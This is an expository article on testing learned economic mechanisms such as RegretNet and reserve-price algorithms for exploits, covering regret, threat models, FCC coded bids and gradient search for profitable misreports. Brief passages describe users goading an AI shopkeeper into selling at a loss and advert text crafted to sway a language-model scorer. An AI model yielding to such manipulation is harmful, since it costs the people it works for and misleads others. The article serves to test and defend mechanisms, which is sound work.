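# Finding and testing for exploits in learned economic mechanisms

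## How economic mechanisms are designed by learning

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing the rules of a market, a vote or a tax so that self-interested people still produce the outcome the designer wants. It works back from that outcome to the rules, whereas game theory takes the rules as given and works out how people will play. A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants report or do into an outcome and payments. In an auction, the standard example, bidders report numbers, and the rule determines who gets the item and what each bidder pays.

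For most of the field's history, economists derived the rules of economic mechanisms by hand and proved their properties. Researchers and companies now also use machine learning to produce these rules. A mechanism is learned if training on data or simulation produces all or part of its rule, or if a trained model carries the rule out. In many cases nobody has proved that participants cannot cheat the rule, so someone has to test it.

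### Why truthful bidding is safe in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol value a painting at 10, 7 and 4 dollars, and each bids that amount. Ann wins and pays 7 dollars, so her utility, which is the value of what she receives minus what she pays, is 3 dollars.

Ann cannot improve on this. If she bids anything else above 7, she still wins, and the price stays at 7 because Bob's bid sets it. If she bids below 7, she loses the painting and her gain of 3 dollars. Bob could win only by bidding above 10, and then he would pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Carol would lose even more by outbidding Ann. The same reasoning holds for other numbers, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what a winner pays, and a truthful bid wins exactly when the price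 is below the bidder's value.

A mechanism with this property is strategyproof, or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible", which means that no participant can gain by a misreport (a bid that differs from her true value), whatever the others report. The second-price auction is also individually rational, meaning no truthful participant ends up worse off than if she had stayed out. Losers pay nothing, and a truthful winner never pays more than the painting is worth to her.

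Now change one thing and let the winner pay her own bid, as in a first-price auction. If Ann bids truthfully she pays 10 for a painting worth 10 and gains nothing. If she bids a cent over 7 she still wins, and gains almost 3 dollars. That missed gain is her regret: the most one bidder could gain by misreporting while the other bids stay fixed. Write $v_i$ for bidder $i$'s true value, $v_{-i}$ for the truthful bids of everyone else, and $u_i(v_i; b)$ for the bidder's utility when the full set of bids is $b$. Then

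$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(v) = \max_{v_i'} \; u_i\big(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(v_i; (v_i, v_{-i})\big).$$

Regret is never negative, since the maximum includes the truthful report. In the second-price auction, it is zero for every bidder at every set of values. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) averages regret over the distribution of bidders' values. If that distribution covers every possible set of values, an auction is strategyproof exactly when the average is zero for each bidder. This replaces a yes-or-no property with a number that a computer can reduce.

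### One item: Myerson's solution

A seller who wants revenue can also set a reserve price, the lowest price she will accept. With a reserve of 8 dollars, Ann pays 8 instead of 7, but with a reserve of 11, the painting stays unsold. The reserve works like an extra bid from the seller, so truthful bidding remains safe as long as she sets it without looking at the bids.

Roger Myerson worked out how high it should be for a single item in 1981. His result has two parts. The first is that in every strategyproof auction where losers pay nothing, a winner must keep winning when she raises her bid, and she pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If raising a bid could lose the item, some bidders would do better to understate their values. If the winner paid more than the lowest winning bid, she would lower her bid towards it. If she paid less, a bidder whose value was just below that threshold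 would overbid to win the item for less than it was worth to her.

The second part picks out the auction of this form that earns the most. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a bidder's value is at most $v$, and $f(v)$ the corresponding density. Myerson replaces each value by a "virtual value",

$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where the subtracted term accounts for the money the seller gives up on higher-value bidders by being willing to sell at $v$. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is not negative. When all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, and $\varphi$ rises with $v$, this amounts to a second-price auction with a reserve at the point where $\varphi$ crosses zero.

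If values are uniform on [0,1], then $F(v) = v$ and $f(v) = 1$, so $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$ and the reserve is 1/2. We can check this with one bidder. A price of $r$ sells with probability $1 - r$ and earns $r(1 - r)$ on average, which peaks at 1/4 when $r = 1/2$. With two bidders, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1/3 on average. The reserve raises that to 5/12, even though a quarter of the time neither bidder's value reaches 1/2 and the seller keeps the item. The best reserve is 1/2 for any number of bidders.

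Real sellers rarely know $F$, but they have records of past bids. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a March 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues, explains that for well-behaved distributions the learning problem then reduces to choosing a single number, the reserve price.

### Why several items defeat hand derivation

*Differentiable Economics*, an overview in Communications of the ACM, reports that more than four decades after Myerson, nobody has a formula for the revenue-maximising auction of two items to two bidders. Running Myerson's auction once per item can earn less than the maximum, even with a single buyer. Suppose the buyer's values for two items are independent and uniform on [0,1], and the pair is worth their sum. Selling each item separately at 1/2 earns 0.5 in total. Offering only the pair, at about 0.82, earns 0.544, because the sum of two values varies less, relative to its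 size, than either value alone. The best possible menu offers one item at 2/3 or both at about 0.86, prices that are not obvious from the single-item solution, and earns 0.55.

Auctions for several items are harder to design because bidders can lie in more ways. A bidder with one value can only overstate or understate it, which is why Myerson's condition is so short. With ten values, a bidder can understate some, overstate others and give up one item to get a better price on the rest, and a strategyproof rule has to make every such combination unprofitable. For some families of value distributions, finding the optimal auction is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting problems that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

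Computers can solve small cases directly. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, who introduced automated mechanism design in the early 2000s, wrote the problem as a linear program with one constraint for each possible lie. Dütting and colleagues tried this for two bidders and three items, rounding each value to one of five levels. The program had about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. Because of the rounding, the resulting auction had an average regret of 0.019 when applied to real-valued bids, and it charged some truthful bidders more than their items were worth to them.

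### RegretNet

In the same work, Dütting and colleagues proposed RegretNet, which drops the list of constraints and trains neural networks to act as the auction. RegretNet took about nine hours on the three-item problem above and brought measured regret below 0.001.

RegretNet consists of two networks that both read the full table of bids. The allocation network outputs, for each item, a probability that each bidder receives it. Its last layer forces those probabilities, together with a leftover share for "nobody gets it", to add up to one, so the auction can never sell an item twice. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and the bidder pays that fraction of the value she reported for her allocation:

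$$p_i = \tilde p_i \sum_j z_{ij} b_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is bidder $i$'s chance of getting item $j$ and $b_{ij}$ is her bid for it. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than her expected value, and individual rationality holds whatever the training does.

Strategyproofness has no such guarantee. A half-trained mechanism might give a bidder item 1 with probability 0.5 and item 2 for certain, and charge her 70% of her reported value for that allocation. If her true values are 0.8 and 0.6, the allocation is worth 1.0 to her and she pays 0.7. If she reports 0.6 and 0.4 instead, and the two networks' outputs barely change, her reported value drops to about 0.7 and her payment to about 0.49, so she gains about 0.21 by lying. Training has to find lies like this one and remove the gain from them.

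It does so with a search inside the training loop. For each sampled set of values and each bidder, the algorithm holds the networks and the other bids fixed and starts from some false bid. It then nudges that bid 25 times in whichever direction raises the bidder's utility most steeply. The gain at the end of the search is the estimated regret, $\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i$. Next the algorithm adjusts the network weights $w$ to reduce the loss

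$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i p_i^w\big(v^{(\ell)}\big) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, \widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i(w)\Big)^2.$$

The first term is average revenue over $L$ sampled sets of values, with a minus sign because training minimises the loss. The other two are penalties for estimated regret. The weights $\lambda_i$ start low and grow by $\rho\,\widehat{\mathrm{rgt}}_i$ at regular intervals, so the loss gives increasing weight to the regret of any bidder who can still profit from lying. In practice, training focuses on raising revenue early on and reduces regret later.

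Dütting and colleagues trained RegretNet on 640,000 sampled sets of values and tested it on 10,000 fresh ones. In testing, they searched much harder for misreports than in training, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. Where theorists already knew the best auction, RegretNet came close to it. In the two-item, one-buyer example, it earned 0.554, compared with the optimum of 0.550. No strategyproof auction can beat the optimum on average, and Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small regret that remained, although sampling noise over 10,000 draws could also produce a gap of that size. For two bidders and two items, where the optimum is unknown, RegretNet earned 0.878, while the best auctions from two older strategyproof families earned 0.860 and 0.862. It also handled five bidders and ten items, a far larger setting than any solved by hand.

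The revenue figures are solid, but the regret figures deserve more caution because a search reports only the best lie it found. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that this estimate can fall below the true regret but never exceed it. Some later networks, including GemNet, avoid the issue because they are strategyproof by construction.

### Three kinds of learned mechanism, and which are in use

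A trained auction network such as RegretNet learns its entire rule before release and applies it unchanged until someone retrains it. An adversary can exploit it with a false bid that the training search missed. In a re-estimated rule, people write the format, such as a second-price auction, and an algorithm refits one or two of its numbers, most often the reserve price, from past bids. A bidder can therefore change tomorrow's price with today's bid. In the third kind of mechanism, a language model quotes prices to customers or judges whether a participant's report is true, and an adversary may be able to sway it with carefully chosen wording.

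**Trained auction networks** are in live use on at least one large platform, and probably on very few. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms*, describe JTransNet, a descendant of RegretNet that sells advertising slots to pairs of one shop and one brand. Several of them work at Meituan, the Chinese delivery and shopping company. They say platforms had not adopted such networks mainly because RegretNet allocates slots by lottery. It outputs probabilities, which a platform cannot always convert into a full page of adverts and which advertisers dislike. JTransNet scores the pairs and gives the slots to the top scorers without a lottery. In a one-month trial on 40% of an unnamed e-commerce platform's traffic, it raised revenue by 1.87% over the previous auction, and the platform then adopted it fully.

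On the platform's own data, with ten shops and ten brands bidding, Zhang and colleagues report an average regret below 0.130 per bidder. Revenue was about 31 per auction, or roughly 1.6 per bidder, so the reported bound allows an average gain from false bidding of around 8% of the average payment. The true regret could be higher, because the search tried only 30 false bids for each bidder, from zero to 1.45 times the true value. They defend the choice on practical grounds, arguing that most advertisers will not bother to find the best false bid because doing so takes effort. That may well be true of advertisers in 2025, but better bidding software could make it false without any change to the auction.

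Zhang and colleagues call JTransNet the first auction network of the nearly strategyproof, revenue-maximising type to reach industry, but an older system may have been the first learned auction of any type to do so. *Neural Auction* (2021), which had funding from Alibaba, reports deploying a learned auction on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where it beat existing auctions on several performance measures at once. Curry and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet deployed very general techniques of this sort for important mechanisms; the JTransNet paper appeared three months later. The evidence for both deployments comes from the people who built the systems. In November 2026, Kong and colleagues still described the opacity of such networks as an obstacle to adoption where stakes are high.

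**Re-estimated rules** are much more common, especially as reserve prices (called "floors" in the trade) in online advertising. They are common because they raise revenue. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment in which setting reserve prices raised a large publisher's revenue by 35% compared with having none.

Google's advertising exchange once set each advertiser's price floor based on its past bids. *With RPO, Advertisers Who Bid Higher Paid Pay Higher Prices Over Time*, a courtroom illustration from the US Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google, gives an example in which two advertisers face the same publisher floor of 1 dollar. The advertiser whose past bids averaged 3 dollars gets a floor of 2 dollars, and the one whose bids averaged 2 dollars gets a floor of 1.50. An internal Google document released by the department lists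 the loss of this system as a side effect of moving the exchange to first-price auctions. A separate planning document, also released by the department, describes the replacement as a model that would automatically set revenue-maximising floors for the new format.

By mid-2026 Google was offering publishers something very similar. Google's *Optimize floor prices in pricing rules (Beta)* describes an opt-in feature in which a machine-learning model sets a floor for each query and adjusts for bidders' long-term behaviour. *Target CPM* describes another opt-in feature, which moves floors up and down around an average that the publisher chooses. *Optimize pricing to reflect inventory's value* describes a milder tool that is on by default. It raises floors that look low compared with what buyers would pay, but does so equally for all bidders, so an advertiser no longer faces a personal floor like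 the one in the courtroom example. These are Google's own product pages, so they are good evidence that the features exist but weak evidence of how many auctions they affect.

**Language models** set prices for real money, but so far on a small scale and mostly as experiments. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and control its stock and prices. The shop lost money in the first phase, when staff goaded Claude into selling goods at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). With newer models and tools the shop turned a profit, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though customers could still manipulate Claude.

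Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager and human staff, in April 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*). By September it was opening its platform to others, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At the end of November it gave three leading models 1,000 dollars for each of 15 online businesses and let them trade for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money and that the model with the smallest average loss sold nothing.

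There is less evidence for language models as judges. Their natural place is in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and someone must rule on what happened before the market can pay out. Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchain contracts, already settles short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices automatically, but those bets need only a price feed. For questions that call for judgement, such as whether a geopolitical event took place by a given date, the company wrote in *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* (2026) that it was still building a system to combine AI models with other data sources.

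## What counts as an exploit and what the designer planned for

A tester has to know what the designer assumed before calling a profitable move an exploit. In a first-price auction, every sensible bidder bids below their true value, and the seller chose the format knowing they would, so a low bid is not an exploit. In a second-price auction, or one run by a trained network like RegretNet, the designer relies on truthful bids, so a bidder who profits from a false one has found a flaw.

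### Strategic behaviour the designer expects

Suppose a first-price auction has two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1], and one of them always bids half her value. Her bid is uniform between 0 and 1/2, so a rival bid of $b$ in that range wins with probability $2b$. A rival with value $v$ then gains $2b(v-b)$ on average, which is highest at $b = v/2$. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a bidder who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to do it. The seller collects half of the higher value, which averages 2/3, so her expected revenue is 1/3. A second-price auction without a reserve earns the same from truthful bidders. The low bids therefore don't reduce the seller's revenue below what she planned for.

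High regret indicates a flaw only when the designer needs people to tell the truth. Regret measures how much more a bidder could have gained by not bidding truthfully. A first-price auction has high regret, as Ann's missed gain of almost 3 dollars showed, but its designer doesn't expect truthful bids.

The designer's expectations follow from a model of who takes part, what they can do, what they know, when they act and what they want. Strategic behaviour that the designer planned for is a best response within that model. An exploit is a way to profit that the designer neither intended nor allowed for.

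### Exploits inside and outside the designer's model

Designers of learned auctions usually model only a narrow range of bidder behavior. When Kong and colleagues check a trained auction's incentives, they let one bidder at a time change its report, while its rivals stay truthful and the public information about bidders and items stays fixed. *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (2025), which proposes a learned advertising auction, also considers only one misreporting advertiser at a time.

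Some exploits lie inside this model. For example, the half-trained network let a bidder gain 0.21 by understating her values. Its designer meant to make all false bids unprofitable, but training had not yet done so for this one. A tester can look for more exploits of this kind with a better search, and the designer can retrain the network on any the search finds.

Other exploits lie outside the model, and no search over one bidder's false bids will find them. Suppose Ann, who values the painting at 10 dollars, persuades Bob to stay away from the second-price auction. The price falls from Bob's bid of 7 dollars to Carol's bid of 4, so Ann saves 3 dollars, which she can share with Bob. The second-price auction has zero regret, so a test based on regret would pass it. A bidder might also enter under a second identity, time its bids to run down a rival's budget, or write text that sways a language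 model. If the seller retrains on past bids, a bidder can shape the training data. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to data poisoning and calls for learning algorithms that withstand it.

An advertiser may also be able to exploit the public information that Kong and colleagues hold fixed. The auction they audit uses a network whose inputs include features that describe each bidder and item. If an advertiser can edit its own description, it can change those inputs without changing its bid.

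Designers cannot close this gap completely. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) argues that any model of a complex system leaves things out, and that designers often treat other agents as noise or assume none is hostile. Harder optimisation makes this worse because it pushes the system towards conditions the model describes badly.

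### Schneier's definition of a hack

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2021) defines "hack" broadly enough to cover markets, taxes and sport. He gives the word two senses. The first is "a clever, unintended exploitation of a system" that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. The second is something the system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. He adds that hacking is not cheating, because the hacker follows the rules while defeating their purpose. He also admits that the definition is subjective, as some borderline cases show.

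A mistake that nobody can profit from is not an exploit. A typo in a 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of 10,000 dollars or more. Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, because no taxpayer can use it to lower a bill. A trained auction that too often leaves items unsold has a similar fault, since the seller loses money but no bidder has found a way to profit. The fault needs fixing, but a search for exploits is the wrong way to find it.

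Some loopholes are deliberate. Schneier says that lobbyists who get a tax break written into a bill are hacking the legislative process, not the tax code. Similarly, bidders who feed misleading bids into a seller's training data attack the process that produces the rule. The finished network may behave exactly as trained, so a tester who examines only the network can miss the problem.

Schneier lists card counting in blackjack as a hack, but it is harder to classify. Casinos have known about it for decades, so it is no longer "unanticipated", yet a counter can still profit where the casino takes no precautions. "Allowed for" is therefore a better criterion than "anticipated". A casino that knows about counting but changes nothing has anticipated it without allowing for it. It could allow for counting by reshuffling often enough to remove the counter's advantage.

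Whether something counts as an exploit can change over time. Hockey players discovered that a curved blade made their shots faster and more accurate, but also made the game more dangerous. The rules did not mention curved blades because nobody had thought of them. Hockey now permits a limited curve, so what began as a hack has become planned behaviour. In a talk reported in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), Schneier said that even the best-thought-out rules will be incomplete or inconsistent. The record of what a designer allowed for therefore needs a date and regular updates.

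### Coded bids in a US spectrum auction

A well-documented example comes from a government auction that used no machine learning. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences to use radio frequencies for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. All the licences stayed open for bidding until a round passed with no new bids, which took 276 rounds. After each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name so that firms could learn from one another, because nobody knew what licences for such a new technology were worth. Bidders could offer any whole number of dollars above a minimum.

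Two companies, Mercury and High Plains, both wanted a licence in Lubbock, Texas (market 264). High Plains was also bidding in Amarillo (market 013). Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock. When High Plains bid there again, Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo. The last three digits of each bid were the other city's market number. Mercury was signalling that it would drive up the price in Amarillo if High Plains kept bidding in Lubbock. High Plains stopped bidding for the Lubbock licence and complained to the FCC. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in the dispute, *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), describes these events.

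Changing the last three digits of a bid costs less than $1,000, but the threat they convey can be expensive for a rival. While USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota (market 378), USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, using the last three digits to refer to Rochester. McLeod had led in Waterloo with $287,000 and had to bid $345,000 to get it back. USWest did the same in other markets, and McLeod eventually gave up Rochester. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched the auction's 23,157 bids for this pattern and identified 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of them with coded digits. Of the 37 bouts, 19 succeeded. Six of the 153 registered bidders started 32 of them.

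The FCC's rules prohibited bidders from disclosing their bids or strategies to one another, and the FCC knew that repeated rounds could help a cartel enforce a deal made elsewhere. But according to the D.C. Circuit, the FCC did not anticipate that bidders might collude through the bidding itself. Each coded bid was a valid offer, submitted on time and based on public information. The FCC had modelled a bid as an offer to pay that also revealed something about a licence's value, but Mercury used bids as threats.

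For later auctions the FCC introduced "click-box" bidding, in which bidders choose how many fixed increments to add and so cannot choose the final digits. This stopped bidders from putting codes in their bids, but they could probably still threaten rivals. In 14 of the 37 bouts the retaliating bidder used no code, because the rival could tell why it had suddenly been outbid elsewhere. Retaliation succeeded in 7 of those 14 bouts, compared with 12 of the 23 that used codes.

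### Intent, broken rules or outcome

The legal dispute over these bids lasted until 2002 and shows how hard it is to define an attack by the rules it breaks. In October 1997 the FCC found that Mercury had violated the rule against collusion and set a penalty of $650,000. It later withdrew the penalty, saying the rule had not given Mercury fair warning. The D.C. Circuit judges thought the rule "probably did prohibit" the coded bids but accepted the FCC's view that it was ambiguous, and Mercury kept its licence.

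A learned auction gives a tester even fewer written rules to check against. Often the only rule about bids is the range they must fall in, so almost any false bid is legal. Some exploits of real markets are legal too. In Manheim's account, Enron legally manipulated electricity prices by planning maintenance around the market's known method of setting them. Defining exploits as rule-breaking would exclude such cases, which are among those a designer most needs to know about.

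Intent was central to the government's antitrust case. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998) announced lawsuits against Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding, along with proposed settlements. In the filings, published as *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998), the department acknowledges that a bid can have many purposes. A firm may want the licence, see a bargain, need to maintain the activity the auction requires, or want to warn off a rival. Competitors often cannot tell the purpose from the bid alone.

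In round 170 Omnipoint bid $1,515,002 for Toledo (market 444), $513,444 for Lancaster and $67,444 for Salisbury. The last two bids ended in Toledo's market number, a code that removed the doubt about why Omnipoint had made them. NextWave took back Lancaster and Salisbury and never bid for Toledo again, although the Justice Department says NextWave would have paid more for it. The department argued that the codes served no legitimate purpose in the auction.

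Even with such evidence, it can be unclear whether a participant meant to break a rule. Mercury's head of bidding strategy admitted using coded bids to threaten rivals, but the FCC accepted in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Reconsideration* (1997) that Mercury had believed the practice was allowed. Intent is even harder to judge in software, since simulated agents that learn to game a tax are only following their reward. Manheim's definition of failures among interacting agents therefore does not require malice.

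The remaining option is to define an exploit by its outcome. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) train an opponent to maximise its own profit against an AI agent and count any tactic that raises that profit, including hard bargaining. This requires no list of known attacks and no judgement about motives. But profit alone does not separate exploits from behaviour the designer planned for. In a first-price auction, one of their test games, an opponent that merely learned to bid less than its value would earn more than one that bid truthfully, and designers of such auctions expect bidders to do this.

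A definition based on the seller's loss has a different problem, which is that the loss can be very hard to measure. Cramton and Schwartz first estimated that bidders paid 12.3 to 17.5 million dollars less for the licences they won through signalling than they otherwise would have, in an auction that raised over 2 billion. The punishing bids had also pushed up other prices by about 5.5 million, so on these figures the signalling did the seller almost no harm.

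Cramton and Schwartz did not trust that conclusion, because firms signal where competition is fierce, so prices there may be high anyway, and because a credible threat can hold prices down in markets where nobody has to carry it out. They compared bidders instead of licences. In two of the three licence groups, the six signalling firms paid $2.50 per person covered and the other firms paid $4.34. Part of that gap came from Sprint, which did not signal and paid far more than anyone else. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, they put the prices at $3.06 and $4.41, a gap of 31% (their draft describes the discount as 36% in one place and about 25% in another). This gap makes the near-zero estimate hard to rely on, but it does not prove that the threats worked, since the signallers may simply have been better buyers.

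The seller may lose nothing when bidders manipulate the mechanism. Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, study bidders who shade their bids to influence a seller that learns from them. They put "attacks" in quotation marks and point out that these strategies do not necessarily reduce revenue. For example, suppose Ann values a painting at 10 dollars. If the seller's reserve price is 11 dollars, the painting stays unsold. If Ann's past bids bring the reserve down to 8, she gains 2 dollars and the seller receives 8 instead of nothing. Ann's gain comes at nobody's expense, so her tactic is not a hack in Schneier's first sense, but it is in his second. The seller still needs to know about it, because she believes that bidders have no reason to misreport, and the same tactic could cost her money in another sale.

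The attacker's profit is the best of these signals for testing before release, provided the tester compares it with the profit the designer's model predicts. The test would flag a bidder who earns more than predicted by using a second account, but not one who bids half her value in the first-price example, because the model predicts that profit. The size of the loss and who bears it then help determine how urgent the repair is. Rules and intent matter more to whoever has to impose a fine or ban an account afterwards.

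### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a written description of the attackers that a system has to withstand. For a mechanism, it should specify who the attacker is, what it sees, what it can do, how often it can try, what it gains and who loses. Wang and colleagues define several of these for each of their games. Players can send free-form messages alongside their formal moves, which opens the games to persuasion. Their analysis excludes any episode in which a player's output does not translate into a valid move. That makes sense in a study of negotiation, but a malformed bid in a live auction could be an attack, so a tester should include it.

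The entry on what the attacker sees is easy to get wrong. Regret is calculated as if the bidder knew its rivals' bids. Real bidders usually know less, but they can learn by trial and error. In Nedelec and colleagues' experiments, strategic bidders find profitable ways to bid without knowing how the seller computes her rule.

The threat model should subtract an attack's costs from its gains. USWest's threat in Waterloo was risky because, if McLeod had not bid again, USWest could have had to pay $313,378 for a licence it had bid on only to punish McLeod.

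In an invented example, a shopping site sells two advertising slots, a banner and a sidebar, to three advertisers each time a visitor arrives. A trained network takes two bids from each advertiser, along with a language model's score for the relevance of each advert, and decides who gets the slots and what they pay. Every Sunday, the site retrains the network on the week's bids. In the designer's model, three independent firms each bid once per visitor for their own profit, the network is fixed, and the adverts are honest.

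| Entry | Answer for this auction |
|---|---|
| Who the attacker is | One advertiser, alone, with a second account or with a partner |
| What it sees | Its own bids, slots and payments, but not its rivals' bids or the network's weights |
| What it can do | Choose its bids and when to place them, rewrite its advert, open accounts, contact rivals |
| How often it can try | 10,000 visitors a day, with retraining once a week |
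| What it gains | The value of its slots minus its payments and the cost of the attack, added up over several weeks |
| Who loses | The site, the other advertisers or the shoppers, depending on the move |

The tester should consider the number of attempts when judging a small gain. A false bid that earns one cent per visitor brings in 100 dollars a day from 10,000 daily visitors. The attacker can also use those visitors to try thousands of different bids. Zhang and colleagues tried 30 false bids per advertiser, which may be a less thorough search than the attacker's.

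The tester next lists the moves and matches each one to a test. The first row of the table below describes planned behaviour, which the tester should record so that nobody later reports it as a flaw.

| Move | Place in the designer's model | Who is likely to lose | Test that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid more for visitors who are likely to buy | Planned | Nobody | None needed |
| Understate the value of the banner to pay less for the sidebar | Inside: a false bid that training missed | The site | Search for profitable false bids, then a proved limit on regret |
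| Bid low all week so that Sunday's retraining lowers prices | Outside: the network is not fixed | The site | Simulated retraining with a bidder who plans ahead |
| Enter extra bids through a second account | Outside: one firm acts as two | The site or the rivals | Search over bids from several identities |
| Agree with a rival on who takes which slot | Outside: the firms are not independent | The site | Search over joint misreports by groups of bidders |
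| Write advert text that inflates the relevance score | Outside: the advert is not honest | The rivals and the shoppers | Trained adversary against the language model |
| Use up a rival's daily budget, then buy cheaply | Outside: one auction affects the next | The rival, then the site | Agents trained in a simulation of the whole day |

To find missing rows, the tester can take each assumption in the designer's model and suppose it is false. Assumptions about what bidders want are easy to overlook. Regret is calculated as if every bidder cared only about its own value minus its payment, but the Department of Justice listed raising a rival's costs as one reason a firm might bid. An advertiser that would accept a small loss to push a competitor off the page needs a separate row, and a search for profitable bids may never find this strategy.

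Each row should also describe how the attacker carries out the move. The FCC could have written "bidders collude" in its threat model and still missed the codes, because it expected bidders to make their agreements outside the auction. "Two bidders divide the markets by putting market numbers in their bids" is specific enough to test. In the shopping site's auction, advertisers cannot see one another's bids, so they cannot use them to signal. If the site began publishing each week's highest bids to help advertisers plan, advertisers could signal through those bids, and the threat model would need another row.

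## Searching for profitable false bids

The threat model for the shopping site's auction includes false bids that training missed. The tester looks for them with the same kind of search that RegretNet's training uses, but searches much more thoroughly, because an attacker can keep trying long after training has stopped.

### How the search works

1. Draw a set of true values for all the bidders from the distribution the designer expects.
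2. Choose one bidder and compute her utility from bidding truthfully.
3. Give her a random false bid, and keep the other bids truthful.
4. Work out how her utility would change if each number in that bid rose slightly. These slopes form the gradient. Move the bid a little way uphill and repeat.
5. Do the same from many other random bids, keep the best result and subtract the truthful utility.
6. Average over all the bidders and many sets of values.

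In symbols, each uphill step is

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma \,\nabla_{b_i} u_i\big(v_i; (b_i, v_{-i})\big),$$

where the learning rate $\gamma$ controls how far the bid moves. If a step leaves the permitted range, the search puts the bid back at the edge.

Suppose a trained auction sells one item, and a bidder's true value for it is 0.8. With her rivals' bids fixed, she gets the results below, and her utility is linear between the bids shown.

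| Bid | Chance of winning | Average payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 (true value) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The auction has a serious flaw at a bid of 0.1, where the bidder usually wins and pays almost nothing. Her regret, the most she can gain by bidding falsely, is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. But a search that starts above 0.3 climbs to the small peak at 0.7 and finds a gain of only 0.01. One random start therefore misses the flaw 70% of the time. Ten random starts all miss it only about 3% of the time, if the step size is right.

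Step size can determine which peak the search finds. From a bid of 0.25, a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the bid by 0.022 per step, and after seven steps the bid is 0.096, with a gain of about 0.18. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step goes from 0.25 to 0.03, past the peak. The slope there is steep in the other direction, so the next step goes to 0.45, and the search then climbs to 0.7. Every search that starts below 0.3 with this learning rate also ends at 0.7. It would therefore report a gain of 0.01 however many random starts it used, unless it kept the best bid it passed through instead of the last one.

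More items make random starts much less useful. If the auction sold ten items and the flaw appeared only when the bidder bid below 0.3 on all of them, about one random start in 170,000 would land in the right region. A search with 1,000 starts would have less than a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

Estimated regret is only a lower limit because the search may miss a more profitable lie. Anyone can confirm a profitable lie by feeding the bid into the auction, but that doesn't rule out a better one. The average also carries sampling error, because the tester tries a finite number of value sets. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) warns that more starts or more steps could reveal larger gains than its own regret figures show. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) addresses the risk of missed lies by proving an upper limit on regret, which is a separate test.

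### What the attacker knows about rival bids

Regret is calculated as if a bidder knew her rivals' bids, so it can overstate what real bidders gain. In the earlier first-price auction, Ann values a painting at 10 dollars. Say her only rival, Bob, is equally likely to bid 3 or 7. If Ann knows Bob's bid, she bids just above it and gains 7 or 3 dollars, which averages 5. If she doesn't know it, her best bid is just above 3, which wins half the time and gains 3.50 on average. A bid just above 7 always wins but gains only 3.

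Knowing the rivals' bids can never hurt Ann, because she can always ignore them. If $g(v_i', v_{-i})$ is the gain from reporting $v_i'$ instead of the truth, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\Big[\max_{v_i'} g(v_i', v_{-i})\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{v_i'} \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[g(v_i', v_{-i})\big].$$

The left side is average regret, and the right side is the most that a bidder who must guess can gain on average. So if the true average regret is small, such a bidder gains little on average. A small estimated regret does not guarantee this, because the estimate may be far below the true value.

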